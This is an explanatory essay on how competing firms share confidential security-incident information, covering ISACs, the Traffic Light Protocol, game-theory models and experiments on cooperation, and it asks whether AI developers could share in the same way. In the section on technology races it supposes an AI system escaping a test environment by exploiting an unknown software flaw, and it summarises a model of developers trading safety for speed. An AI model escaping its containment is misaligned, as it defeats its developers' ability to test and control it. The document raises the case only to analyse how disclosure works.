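# How competing firms come to share confidential incident information, and whether AI developers can do the same

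## What information-sharing groups are and what they ask rivals to disclose

An information-sharing group is a standing body through which firms in one sector exchange confidential information about threats, incidents and defences. Banks, power companies, airlines, hospitals and carmakers run such groups, mostly for cyber security. Many of the members compete for the same customers. Some groups have their own analysts and software, while others are just a few dozen specialists who meet every quarter.

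The difficulty is that a disclosure helps other firms but exposes the firm that makes it. In an invented example, a caller posing as a contractor persuades the help desk at Bank A to reset a password, installs an ordinary remote-support program, and copies the records of 4,000 customers. Bank A notices eleven days later. Every other bank with a help desk would like to know how the caller did it. If Bank A tells them, it spares them the same trick, but its account may also reach the customers' lawyers, a regulator, a newspaper or the sales staff of Bank B. Johnson, Badger and colleagues (2016) write in *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* that organisations that share can improve their own security as well as that of others. Bank A might learn, for example, that the same caller has been trying elsewhere, but it is exposed as soon as it shares, and that benefit is uncertain and comes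 later.

### Where the groups come from

In the United States, an information-sharing group is usually called an Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or ISAC. A presidential commission under Robert T. Marsh recommended such centres in the late 1990s to link government with the industries that run critical infrastructure, according to *Information Sharing and Analysis Centres (ISACs)*, a 2017 study by ENISA, the European Union's cyber security agency. President Clinton took up the idea in 1998 in Presidential Decision Directive 63, which encouraged the private sector to set them up. By the time of the ENISA study, 23 sector centres belonged to a national council.

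In *Executive Order 13691* (2015), President Obama told the Department of Homeland Security to encourage a wider category of groups, called "Information Sharing and Analysis Organizations" (ISAOs). Firms could form one by sector, by region or around "any other affinity", including a single emerging threat, and could run it for profit. The order also provided for a non-governmental body to write voluntary standards for ISAOs. Congress added legal protection for sharing later that year, in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Act).

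### Sharing, reporting and response

Bank A's break-in sets off three flows of information, and people often call all of them "sharing". The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) recently tried to separate them in an issue brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (12 May 2026). The FMF is a non-profit through which six large AI developers exchange safety and security information.

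Incident response means containing and recovering from damage in real time. Bank A's technical, legal and security staff lead it, perhaps with outside investigators. Incident reporting means formally notifying an authority of an event that meets a set definition, usually because a law requires it, and the information mostly travels one way. Information sharing runs continuously and in several directions to help participants prevent the next incident.

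The distinction matters because a badly designed reporting duty can discourage sharing. The Frontier Model Forum argues in a brief that if taking part in a sharing forum exposes a firm to reporting requirements, the firm will rationally limit what it tells the forum. It also assigns near misses and other low-severity events mainly to voluntary channels, because it expects many of them to fall below any sensible threshold for formal reports.

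The members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) are among the companies that reporting laws would bind, so the FMF has a stake in the narrow duties it prefers. But ENISA, a public agency with no such stake, had already taken a similar position, that laws can compel incident reporting but do not increase trust or collaboration. The FMF counts exchanges with governments, researchers and civil society as information sharing, which is broader than the hard case of a firm telling its competitors.

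### The ladder of sensitivity

What a firm can tell its competitors ranges from the harmless to the very damaging. The ISAO Standards Organization's *Guidelines for Establishing an ISAO* (2016), a draft from the body that the executive order called for, has a long list of possibilities that includes public news reports, malicious addresses and attacks that particular companies have seen on their own networks. The draft leaves each group free to choose among them. Arranged by how much they give away about the firm, the main kinds form a ladder:

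1. Public advice. "Ask contractors for a second proof of identity before resetting a password." Anyone could publish this, and it reveals nothing about Bank A.
2. Indicators, the technical traces of an attack. Here, the internet address from which the intruder connected, or the signature of a malicious file. Another bank can block either one without knowing who the victim was.
3. Attack methods. The caller poses as a contractor, obtains a reset and then uses legitimate support software that security tools tend to ignore. NIST (2017), the US standards institute, describes threat intelligence reports as prose documents that cover such techniques along with the attackers and their targets.
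4. Near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. At Bank C the same caller got as far as a new password before a supervisor became suspicious and locked the account. Nobody lost anything, yet the story shows that Bank C's procedure failed.
5. Incident accounts with the firm's name. Bank A lost 4,000 records because contractors' accounts had no second login check, and it took eleven days to notice.

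The order is approximate, because some indicators identify the victim outright. A fake login page, for example, may have the bank's name in its address. Awkwardly, more sensitive information also tends to be more useful. An intruder can switch to a new address in minutes, while a weakness in help-desk procedure may persist at every bank in the country for years. The ISAO Standards Organization says that sharing between people is slower than sharing between machines, but more valuable when the firm explains how it spotted and stopped the attack.

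Groups differ in how much sensitive information they ask members to share. Under its *Operating Rules*, FS-ISAC, the financial sector's centre, invites members to submit data breaches and the lessons they drew from them, but submission is voluntary. CI-ISAC, an Australian centre open to all critical infrastructure sectors, makes "frankness" its first principle. But its *Operating Rules* (2026) let members withhold what the centre calls "Member Sensitive Elements of Information", and a member who comes across another member's by accident must destroy it and discreetly tell the owner.

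### One incident, step by step

Suppose Bank A decides to tell. The mechanics below follow FS-ISAC's rules, with other groups where they differ.

An analyst at the bank writes up the break-in. A company lawyer will probably read the draft before the analyst shares it, and may cut the mention of the eleven days. The analyst then enters the report in the centre's alert application, though she could also send it directly to the centre's intelligence staff or post it to a members' email list.

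FS-ISAC's software then checks that the submission comes from a member and extracts the indicators. The alert FS-ISAC sends out doesn't name Bank A unless the bank has explicitly agreed to be named. The centre acts as a trusted third party, a neutral body that receives members' data, removes identities and returns analysis. CI-ISAC promises to anonymise submissions before its own intelligence office processes them. ENISA found that centres that have no step for validating information usually rely on a mailing list instead, where everyone can see who sent what.

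The ISAO Standards Organization notes that a member may feel safer sharing information without its name attached, but that recipients can have more confidence in the information if they know the source. Anonymity also protects less than it seems to in a small sector, where a rival can often guess the victim from the details.

The analyst must also mark the submission to show how far recipients may pass it on. The marks come from the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), which a British government centre for infrastructure security established in 1999, according to SecurityWeek's *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 Brings Wording Improvements, Label Changes*. An international forum of incident-response teams, FIRST, now maintains the standard. Version 2.0 of FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, in use since August 2022, has four labels, one of them with a stricter variant:

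| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | The individual recipients only; in a meeting, the people present |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, plus the organisation's clients who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

Bank A would probably choose AMBER. This label also affects sharing within the group, according to the *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022) from CISA, the US cyber security agency. The group's managers may pass AMBER material from the bank to members, but an ordinary member who receives it may not forward it to the others. With AMBER+STRICT, even the managers must ask the bank before passing it on.

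The labels are a convention with no legal force, according to CISA. The White House's *Federal Government Use of TLP* (2024) says the same, although it describes the protocol as accepted worldwide. Organizations also apply the labels differently. FS-ISAC still uses WHITE, the older name for CLEAR, and treats unmarked information as AMBER, while CISA advises people to assume that unmarked remarks in conversation are CLEAR. Someone who moves between the two settings could therefore disclose confidential information by mistake.

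The centre then analyses the submissions. FS-ISAC compares indicators with commercial data and earlier submissions, and its analysts assess each submission. In the invented case, they find that the address from Bank A's logs also appears in a report from Bank C, which is evidence of a campaign. However, in an ENISA study covering 17 EU countries, many of the experts interviewed said that most centres lacked a team to do this analysis.

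FS-ISAC sends alerts to preset groups of members, such as those in the same region or with a shared interest, and supplies indicators in a machine-readable feed. It also holds regional calls on current threats twice a month and special calls for urgent matters.

Finally, Bank B, a rival, uses the information. Its software blocks the address before any employee has read the alert. Its security team searches the bank's records for the remote-support program, and the help desk manager tells staff to call contractors back on a number already on file. Bank B needed only an indicator to block the address, but it needed an explanation of what had gone wrong to change the help desk's procedure.

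### The standard tools for building trust

At each of those steps, Bank A relies on people it does not control. Information-sharing groups use much the same precautions, each meant to guard against a different kind of betrayal or neglect.

Information-sharing groups vet who can join. FS-ISAC admits regulated financial firms and their trade associations, and gives sellers of security products a separate status without access to the alert application. It keeps regulators and supervisors out of its channels, apart from authorised staff who need the information for purposes such as protecting their own systems. ENISA's account of the problems both groups cause suggests why, since regulators can base rules on what they hear and security companies can use it in sales pitches. Central banks and regulators have their own forum, where FS-ISAC's *CERES Operating Rules* allow them to be anonymous too,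 so that a submission will "pose no competitive threat".

A non-disclosure agreement guards against leaks by members. ENISA recommends a mutual agreement that sets out what information is covered, how it may be used, what exceptions apply and what the penalties are for a breach. FS-ISAC acknowledges that a court order may force a member to hand over confidential material. It asks only for advance notice, where the law allows it, so that the affected firms can seek protection from the court. CI-ISAC's rules bind members but give them no contractual claim for damages. Bank A can therefore expect these agreements to protect it better against leaks by other members than against a plaintiff who seeks its information through a court.

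Having named representatives also helps, because people are unlikely to confide in a stranger who may be gone by the next meeting. At REN-ISAC, which serves universities and research institutions, the institution is the member but trusted individuals in defined roles represent it, according to REN-ISAC's *Membership Guide*. ENISA advises each firm to send one permanent representative, with one regular stand-in. In every interview for its study, experts called personal relations the most important part of building trust. Most of these experts were involved in the groups or in supporting them, so the finding shows what insiders believe rather than a measured effect. The same experts also said that this kind of trust can be lost when a person changes jobs.

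Regular meetings give those relationships time to form. CI-ISAC's threat forum meets by video every fortnight. In Europe, ENISA found that centres most commonly interacted through face-to-face meetings, typically two to four a year, and experts recommended a social event afterwards. ENISA also found "circles of trust" inside many groups, where all members receive the technical details but an inner circle, usually the steering committee, gets a fuller account. A group that appears open may therefore share its most sensitive material among only a few people.

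Information-sharing groups limit how members may use what they learn, because firms fear that competitors will exploit it. Members of CI-ISAC may use shared information only for cyber security and must not use it to gain a competitive advantage. FS-ISAC bans discussion of any firm's prices, terms or plans, which also keeps members within antitrust law. The Frontier Model Forum restricts recipients to a list of safety and security uses. Such limits are hard to enforce. If a salesman at Bank B hints to a customer that Bank A has had "problems", Bank A will struggle to prove where he heard it.

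Expulsion is the main penalty a group can impose by itself. A member of FS-ISAC that breaks the competition rules can lose its membership and its remaining fees, and former members must still honour the labels on information they received. ENISA would let groups remove firms that take information without sharing any, provided the groups follow a fair and documented procedure. The threat of expulsion protects the whole group as well as the injured member. The working-group guidelines of ETIS, a telecoms association, warn that mishandled information may make members less willing to share in future.

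ENISA says that trust cannot be enforced, and advises new groups to start small and let trust spread from people who already know one another. It recommends the traffic-light labels especially early on, before members trust each other much.

### Four dates for comparing groups

A group can adopt all these tools in its first months, yet years may pass before a member describes one of its own failures. Four dates distinguish setting up the group from achieving that result, and they can be used to compare industries as different as banking and aviation.

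The first date is the founding, when firms create the body rather than announce plans for it. The second is when members sign written rules on confidentiality and use. The third is the first regular exchange of indicators, in which members contribute their own rather than only receive those sent out by a government or the centre's staff. The fourth is the first regular exchange of incident accounts, in which members tell one another what went wrong in their own firms, how it happened, and what damage it did. The time to sensitive sharing is the interval from the first date to the fourth.

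Sharing is not "regular" if it happens only during a single crisis. An account can count towards the fourth date even if the centre has removed the firm's name. Attributed sharing, in which the other members know which firm an account came from, is a further step, and some groups never ask for it.

The first two dates are usually recorded in a press release or a signed document. The fourth is much harder to establish because the exchange happens in closed meetings, often under TLP:RED, and an outsider may have only a participant's recollection. The dates can also fall out of order, since specialists who have known each other for years may swap accounts by telephone long before their employers sign anything.

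## Economic models and laboratory experiments on sharing between rivals

A firm that signs a sharing agreement still has to decide whether it gains by honouring it. Economists study that decision with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Their models represent a sharing group as a few firms and a few numbers, and laboratory experiments test whether people behave as the models predict. Both methods are useful for identifying why firms stay silent, including some reasons that confidentiality rules don't address, but neither can predict how many years a new group will wait for its first frank account of an incident.

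### Free riding

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, model two firms that each protect one set of data. A firm that spends more on security lowers its chance of a breach, with diminishing returns. Its partner's spending also lowers that chance, but only in proportion to how much security information the partner shares. To make disclosure as harmless as possible, they assume that it causes no embarrassment or lawsuits and that a breach at one firm sends no customers to the other.

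They first suppose that the group can force its members to share. Each firm then spends less on its own defences because it benefits from its partner's work for free. In their simplest case, a dollar of shared work replaces a dollar of the firm's own. If each firm would spend $100,000 alone and must share half of what it knows, each now spends about $67,000 and receives the equivalent of $33,000 from the other. Both are as safe as before, for two-thirds of the money. Under other assumptions, security can improve or get slightly worse. In one of their numerical examples, the chance of a breach rises from 0.185% to 0.194%, but the firm's total expected cost still falls.

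When the firms can then choose how much to share, the only equilibrium (a set of choices where no firm gains by changing its own choice alone) is for both to share nothing. If Bank A shares more with Bank B, Bank B can cut its security budget, and it then has less worth sharing with Bank A. A non-disclosure agreement doesn't prevent this, because Bank B can cut its budget without leaking anything.

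Gordon and colleagues propose charging each member for the losses that the other members suffer, and refunding a fixed sum equal to the losses those members would expect if everyone shared fully. Bank A would then care about Bank B's breaches as much as its own. But the group would need to verify every member's losses and know how each firm's spending affects its risk, and a group that could collect all that would already have most of the incident accounts it wanted. Requiring members to contribute, as the Cyber Threat Alliance does, is a cruder remedy for the same problem.

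### Whether closer competition helps or hurts

*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) adds customers, who play no part in that model. Two firms that sell similar products first choose how much to invest in security and how much to tell each other, and then set prices. What a firm shares may leak and drive customers away, but customers who know that the firms are cooperating on security feel safer and buy more.

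Gal-Or and Ghose find that firms share more when their products are closer substitutes, which is surprising if one sees competition as the main obstacle. They explain this by the effect of sharing on prices. When Bank A shares information, customers find Bank B more attractive, so Bank B can raise its fees. Bank A can then raise its own fees without losing as many customers. This benefits firms most where price competition is strongest. Larger firms also share more, because any gain applies to more sales. Firms never share everything, because Gal-Or and Ghose assume that the cost of leaks eventually outweighs the benefit.

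The result depends on sharing reassuring customers and so raising demand. If sharing lowered demand, the only symmetric equilibrium would be one in which no firm shares. Gal-Or and Ghose have in mind companies such as makers of security software, whose corporate buyers may well notice that a supplier belongs to an ISAC. A bank's depositors probably don't notice whether it belongs to one, and they certainly never hear what its analysts say there. Firms have also long worried about leaks. In January 2003 Next Generation Software Services cut its ties with CERT, a government-sponsored reporting centre, after accusing it of passing the company's vulnerability reports to third parties.

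The economist Jeremy Stein reached nearly the opposite conclusion in a 2008 model, which Ganglmair, Holcomb and Myung (2019), in *Expectations of Reciprocity when Competitors Share Information*, set out and extend. Two rivals take turns to come up with ideas that reduce production costs. A firm that shares an idea gives the other a chance to improve on it and reply. A firm that keeps the idea gets an immediate cost advantage, but the conversation stops. If both firms always share whatever they have, the exchange can last when

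p × β ≥ θ

where p is the chance that a firm has a new idea when its turn comes, β is the fraction to which each idea reduces costs, and θ is the part of the market in which the two compete for the same customers. With p = 0.9 and β = 0.75, sharing can survive as long as the rivals fight over no more than about two-thirds of the market. More competition makes it harder.

Stein's version seems closer to incident accounts, because the benefit goes privately to the recipient. But the fit is imperfect, because his firms exchange good ideas, which don't carry the legal risk that incidents do.

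### Engineers who trade know-how anyway

The best-known example of rivals sharing valuable information in practice comes from the steel industry. In the 1980s, von Hippel interviewed managers at eleven American "minimills", plants that melt scrap in electric furnaces, for *Cooperation Between Rivals* (1988). He chose the four largest firms, six more at random, and one that other managers had called unusual. Ten of the eleven said they routinely traded proprietary production know-how, sometimes with direct competitors. They also trained a competitor's workers for free or sent staff to help set up its equipment. The exception, Quanex, thought it had nothing to learn from the others.

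An engineer with a problem typically telephoned someone he had met at a conference. The person he called judged whether the information was vital to his own firm and whether the caller was likely to be useful later. Nobody kept a tally of favours, but people felt a strong obligation to return them. Managers at both Bayou Steel and Chaparral said the trading "must be reciprocal". Von Hippel could not check the managers' descriptions of this trading, though they were detailed and very similar.

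In his explanation, R is what a piece of know-how earns a firm once a rival has it too, and ΔR is the extra it earns while the rival does not. Each of two firms starts with one piece. If they trade, each ends up with 2R. If neither shares, each has R + ΔR. A firm that takes without giving gets 2R + ΔR and leaves the other with R. When R is greater than ΔR, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm earns more by holding back, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they trade than if neither shares. Firms that expect to deal with each other repeatedly can escape the dilemma. When ΔR is greater than R, both firms earn less by trading than if neither shares.

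Aerospace engineers told von Hippel that they normally answered rivals' questions freely, but stopped before a competition for an important government contract and resumed once someone had won it. Their know-how was more valuable to keep then, because rivals had no time to work it out for themselves.

Some know-how is also worth spreading for its own sake. Von Hippel's examples include information about safety hazards, such as the dangers of dioxin among chemical companies, which is encouraging for incident sharing. However, ΔR covers only the competitive advantage a firm gives up. Bank A's account of its help desk contains no advantage worth guarding, but the bank would still worry about regulators and plaintiffs. Know-how trading therefore shows that rivalry alone need not prevent candour, but it does not show that firms will admit their failures.

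### A worked example: cost, patience and detection

The following example, which uses invented numbers, makes "again and again" exact. Two firms each have one incident to report every quarter. Each gains b from the other's disclosure and loses c from its own, with b greater than c. A withheld incident comes to light with probability p, and once it does, sharing ends for good. The firms weight the next quarter by δ, which is between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.9, a benefit next quarter counts for nine-tenths of the same benefit today.

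Call the value of continued sharing V. Each period brings b − c, followed by the same prospect again with weight δ, so

V = (b − c) + δV, which gives V = (b − c) / (1 − δ).

A firm that withholds once still receives b and saves c. With probability 1 − p nobody finds out and sharing carries on, so its prospects are b + δ(1 − p)V. Disclosure is at least as good when

(b − c) + δV ≥ b + δ(1 − p)V, or δpV ≥ c.

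The left side is the future that the firm puts at risk, and the right side is what it saves today. Substituting for V and rearranging gives

δ ≥ c / (c + p(b − c)).

If withholding once doesn't pay, no longer pattern of withholding pays either. With b = 10, the least weight that the firms must put on the next period is:

| Chance that a withheld incident comes to light | Cheap disclosure (c = 1) | Middling (c = 4) | Costly (c = 8) |
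|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

In the middle row, firms that care only modestly about the future will exchange malicious addresses (c = 1), but firms must value next quarter almost as highly as this one to exchange incident accounts (c = 8). This is a good reason for a new group to begin with information that has a low c, because nearly any set of founders can sustain that exchange. The formula leaves out a second reason, which is that members learn about each other along the way. A firm that has watched its rivals keep small promises for two years can better guess how they will treat a large one.

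Cost matters only in relation to benefit. An incident account that costs eight times as much as an indicator and is also worth eight times as much (b = 80, c = 8) needs the same weight of 0.36. Sharing sensitive accounts can therefore work, but it fails when the risk to the discloser grows faster than the accounts' usefulness to everyone else. A group can try to reduce that risk or make the accounts more useful.

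Detection is the harder problem, because as its probability p approaches zero, the patience threshold approaches 1, which no realistic firm can meet. A stolen customer database often comes to light when someone sells it or customers complain, but a near miss usually leaves no trace outside the company. If Bank C never mentions the supervisor who locked the account, no rival will know that anything happened. The threat of ending cooperation is therefore weakest for near misses, even though they are less embarrassing than real losses.

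Removing Bank A's name from an incident report lowers c, but it may also lower p, because members can't tell who has stopped contributing. A trusted third party that knows the names and counts each member's contributions can avoid some of that drop in p.

### What a monitor adds

*Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2016) addresses the detection of concealment. In its model, any number of firms decide in each round whether to disclose fully or conceal something. In the simplest version, a firm gains G from every other firm that discloses and loses L if it discloses itself. With ten firms, G = 1 and L = 8, all would be better off if everyone disclosed, because each would gain 9 and lose 8. But a firm avoids the loss of 8 by concealing, whatever the others do, so in a single round nobody shares.

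When the rounds continue indefinitely, firms can base how much they share on how others have behaved, but they observe that behaviour imperfectly. Naghizadeh and Liu model this by giving each firm a signal about every other firm. The signal flags a firm that is concealing something with probability α (above one-half) and wrongly flags an honest firm with probability ε (below one-half). They study two arrangements.

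In one arrangement, members report their suspicions of each other on a common platform. One firm's suspicion is weak evidence, but several independent suspicions of the same member are much stronger and help the group tell who is at fault. The scheme uses a firm's report only to judge other members, not to set that firm's own reward, so the firm gains nothing by lying. In the other arrangement, an outside monitor publishes an assessment of every member. Commercial security ratings, which score companies on signs visible from the internet, might serve as these assessments. A firm that had a poor score but reported no incidents would attract suspicion.

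Either arrangement can sustain almost complete disclosure if the firms are patient enough. Better monitoring also reduces the severity of the punishments needed. In Naghizadeh and Liu's two-firm example, the suspected firm's future benefits fall and the other firm's rise, so the two are never punished at the same time.

That refinement matters because, under permanent punishment, a single false alarm ends sharing for good. If sharing in the worked example with p = 0.2 also collapses with probability 0.05 in a period when both firms have been honest, the patience threshold for less sensitive information rises from 0.36 to 0.43. For c = 8 it rises above 1, so even the most patient firm would not share. A group that expels members on thin evidence may therefore lose its most sensitive exchanges first.

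Naghizadeh and Liu prove that cooperation is possible, but not that it is likely. Universal silence remains an equilibrium, and they do not calculate how patient firms must be for a given quality of monitoring. They also do not consider that a firm might falsely accuse a competitor to damage it. Monitoring also requires observable evidence. An outside rating may detect unpatched servers, but it cannot detect what happened at a help desk. For incidents that leave no external sign, α would have to come from people: an employee who changed jobs, a supplier who works for both firms, or a representative who stops attending meetings.

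### What happens when people play these games

Experimenters reproduce an uncertain future by ending a game at random. After each round, two participants might have a 90% chance of playing another round together, which makes δ equal to 0.9. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pools data from 15 papers that used the prisoner's dilemma, covering 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices. Nearly three-quarters of the participants came from Dal Bó and Fréchette's own experiments, but the main results hold without them.

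From these data they estimated how often people would cooperate in the opening round of a game with payoffs taken from a classic 1978 experiment:

| Experience | Chance of another round: 10.5% | Chance of another round: 89.5% |
|---|---|---|
| First game | 49% | 62% |
| Seventh game | 30% | 69% |
| Fifteenth game | 20% | 81% |

The prospect of future rounds raises cooperation by 14 percentage points among beginners and by 61 points among people who have played many games. Participants had to learn from experience that cooperation benefits them only when the relationship is likely to last. This is a little discouraging for sharing groups, because a student can play fifteen games in an afternoon, while a bank may join two or three groups in a generation. The result for beginners could therefore be the more relevant one. Staff who have already served in a successful group elsewhere would be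 valuable because they bring experience that the bank lacks.

Cooperation also falls as the temptation to cheat and the loss from trusting a cheat grow. In an experiment with 266 participants, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, found that cooperation fell to low levels as participants gained experience wherever the incentives could not support it. Even where the incentives could support it, many participants did not cooperate. According to the later survey, cooperation rates are high only when cooperating is worth trying despite real doubt about what the other player will do. A group should therefore aim to be well above the threshold in the worked example.

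Experiments with imperfect monitoring are consistent with the theory. Masaki Aoyagi and Guillaume Fréchette found in 2009 that cooperation declined as the public signal of players' behaviour became noisier. Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber reported in 2012 that, when players' actions sometimes misfired, the successful players let a first offence pass and many returned to cooperation after punishing someone. Both habits differ from the rule that cooperation "ends for good" after an offence, which simplifies the algebra.

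Communication greatly increases cooperation in social dilemma experiments. Daniel Balliet's 2010 meta-analysis put the average effect at about one standard deviation, and found it considerably stronger for face-to-face discussion than for written messages. The participants did not have lawyers reviewing what they said, as company staff might, but the difference fits the importance that ENISA's experts attach to meeting in person.

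The experiment by Ganglmair and colleagues comes closest to sharing between competitors. They recruited 100 students at the University of Texas at Dallas, who earned an average of $19.30. Each played a fund manager who competed with another manager for investors' money and could share investment ideas or keep them, as in Stein's model. Pairs were anonymous and changed after each match. Across four versions of the game, the first and second managers each had either a 50% or a 90% chance of finding a new idea on their turn.

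When both had a 90% chance, the first manager shared in 89% of matches. When both had a 50% chance, the first manager still shared in 59%, although Ganglmair and colleagues had set the payoffs in that version so that sharing brought no net benefit, even with a rival who always replied. Many people evidently start out willing to take the risk.

Before each decision, participants also estimated how likely their rival was to share in return. A participant whose estimate was 10 points higher was 5.6 points more likely to share. A 10-point increase in the rival's chance of finding an idea raised the likelihood of sharing by only 3.5 points. People's beliefs about a rival's intentions therefore mattered more than what the rival could offer, which agrees with what members of real groups report in surveys. However, the experimenters did not assign these beliefs. Generous people may both share more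 and expect more sharing from others, in which case the 5.6-point figure would overstate what a group could gain by changing its members' expectations.

Participants who had met a concealing rival in an earlier match were 8 percentage points less likely to share with the next one. In the full sample, this effect disappeared once the analysis accounted for whether the participant had also concealed an idea. Among participants whose behaviour varied from match to match, the effect was about 21 percentage points, even after accounting for their own concealment and individual differences. One betrayal in a sharing group could plausibly make a firm's staff wary of the next group they join.

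Few experiments test incident sharing directly. The fund managers shared profitable ideas, and players of the prisoner's dilemma only choose between two options. Nobody in these studies had to admit a mistake to a competitor who could use it against them.

### Races in which an incident reveals progress

A disclosure reveals a firm's weaknesses to rivals, and in a technology race it may also show them how far ahead the firm is. If an AI developer reports that one of its systems escaped from a test environment by exploiting an unknown flaw in the software, competitors learn that the test environment was inadequate. They also learn that the developer has a system that can find such flaws.

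Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman analysed how that second kind of knowledge affects risk in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams with different levels of capability compete to build a powerful AI first. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI causes no disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest capability minus safety level. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds losing to another. At full enmity, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

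Two teams at full enmity, with capabilities that are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, show how knowledge changes their behaviour:

- If neither team knows any capability, even its own, both choose a safety level of 0.5.
- If each knows only its own, it chooses half that figure. The winner's safety then averages one-third.
- If both capabilities are public, the leader can be only as careful as its lead is long. With a lead of 0.1 it must cut safety to 0.1, or the other team could overtake it by abandoning safety altogether. The average lead is one-third, so the winner's safety again averages one-third.

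Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman concluded that danger increases as teams learn more about capabilities, including their own. In this two-team case, the whole increase in average risk comes from teams learning about their own capabilities, which real developers do anyway. An incident account would move them from knowing only their own capabilities to knowing each other's as well. Average risk would stay the same, but the risk in a given race would then depend on the gap between the teams. Teams that learn they are level could start to rush, while a team that learns it is far ahead could slow down. The less hostile the teams are, the more cautious the leader can be at any given lead, since the trailing team would rather lose to a careful winner than win recklessly.

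In the model, safety work only slows development. A good incident account might also make safety work quicker for everyone, which the model doesn't allow for. A rival that learns how the test environment failed can fix its own in a day instead of a month. Whether an account reduces risk would then depend on how much of it concerns the failed safeguard and how much concerns the system's abilities. These are sometimes easy to separate, but in the escape example, describing one would reveal most of the other.

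Races also weaken the incentive to share that comes from repeated dealings. If one firm may soon win outright, δ has to include the chance that the next period will be worth nothing to the firms. In the worked example at c = 8 and p = 0.2, a 5% chance per quarter that the race ends is enough to make withholding the better choice, even for firms that are otherwise perfectly patient. Von Hippel's aerospace engineers withheld information in much this way before a big contract, but they could resume sharing afterwards. How far AI development resembles a race with a single finish is a separate question.

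### From equations and students to firms

People within a firm can disagree about sharing, so the firm doesn't always act as a single player. When engineers at one of the minimills von Hippel studied told a competitor about a rolling technique that had earned the mill an extra $140 a ton, its sales department was furious with them. At Bank A, the analyst may want her peers' help while the lawyer wants no written record, and the bank's choice depends on which of them has the final say. No value of δ can represent this disagreement. A group might therefore make more progress by winning over the lawyers than by persuading anyone that sharing is worthwhile.

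The costs also differ in kind. A student who trusts the wrong partner is certain to lose a few dollars immediately, while Bank A's disclosure will probably cost it nothing but carries a small chance of a lawsuit that costs millions. Averaging the bank's possible outcomes into one number, such as c = 8, hides the possibility that executives would refuse the risk at any reasonable average cost. The values of b, c and p in the worked example are invented, so the thresholds show the direction of each factor's effect but cannot be used to predict whether a particular group will succeed.

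Experimenters also assign partners, usually strangers, whereas sharing groups choose their members and often start among friends. Laboratory results therefore probably understate how readily small groups of specialists share. They may overstate it for large groups, where new members arrive every month and nobody remembers who withheld what. The Dallas sessions lasted between 80 and 120 minutes, and the models count time in periods of no fixed length, so only the records of actual groups can show whether a period of trust-building takes a month or several years.

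## What members report and what they are measured to share

Switzerland's national ISAC, MELANI-net, had 424 members in late 2017. They were senior managers in charge of cyber security at banks, power companies, health organisations, telecoms firms and public bodies. The government checked their backgrounds before admitting them, but sharing was voluntary. Members could comment on warnings on the group's message board, and two members who wanted to discuss the details then met in person, perhaps over lunch.

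Mermoud, Keupp and colleagues (2019), in *To share or not to share*, asked all 424 members how much they shared and what they thought of sharing. They received 262 replies (62%), but missing answers reduced the main analysis to 188 people. They studied individual managers rather than firms because a manager may care more about fairness or her own workload than about her employer's goals. They expected members to share more if they thought sharing was worthwhile, hoped for something in return, wanted better standing in the group or trusted what colleagues told them, and to share less if it took a lot of effort. They asked separately about hopes of getting help from colleagues later and hopes of a higher salary, a bonus or a safer job.

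The frequency score came from five statements, such as "I frequently share my information security knowledge with MELANI", which members rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Mermoud and colleagues measured what they called intensity by asking how often a member commented on information that others had posted, in seven steps from "never" to "every time". The table gives the links they found after allowing for age, education, industry and length of membership.

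| What the member believed | Volunteering information | Responding to others |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues will help me in return | More | More |
| Sharing is slow and laborious | Less | Less |
| Colleagues' knowledge is reliable and useful | More | No clear link |
| I will gain in pay or job security | More | No clear link |
| Sharing reduces security risks | No clear link | More |
| Sharing improves my reputation | No clear link | No clear link |

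Only expected help and effort predicted both kinds of sharing. The effects were modest. A member who rated the effort one point higher scored about a quarter of a point lower on sharing frequency.

The result for reputation was unexpected. Mermoud and colleagues suggest that their questions suited public online communities, where people compete for esteem, better than a closed group handling secrets. The link with pay is also odd, because most members did not expect such a reward. Those who did may have wanted to look productive to their bosses. The link with pay almost disappeared among members whose trust in their colleagues' knowledge was well above average, but expecting help mattered about equally at every level of trust. The Dallas fund managers in Ganglmair's study similarly shared more when they expected their rival to reply.

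Mermoud and colleagues measured trust narrowly, by asking whether colleagues' knowledge was reliable, effective and useful. They dropped a statement that colleagues would not take advantage of what they learned, because the answers to it did not fit with the rest. A manager at Bank A might think highly of Bank B's analyst and still not want her to know that a break-in at Bank A went unnoticed for eleven days. The survey therefore cannot settle whether fear of betrayal keeps members quiet, which is what most people mean when they call trust essential.

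The survey also provides little evidence about incident accounts in particular, since only one of the five frequency statements mentions incidents. Many members worked in different industries and so did not compete with each other. The group's deputy head sent out the questionnaire, and although the answers were anonymous, members who never shared may have been less inclined to reply. Because the survey took place only once, it can't show whether sharing or the expectation of help came first. People who share a lot may expect help because they have already received it.

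Even so, members favoured sharing much more than they practised it. Attitudes to sharing averaged 4.10 out of 5, and nobody scored below the neutral midpoint. Frequency of sharing averaged 2.68, on the "disagree" side of the scale. On intensity, the average member fell between commenting on less than 10% of possible occasions and commenting on about 30%. Persuading these managers that sharing is a good idea would have achieved little, since they already thought so.

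### Legal worries and lack of time

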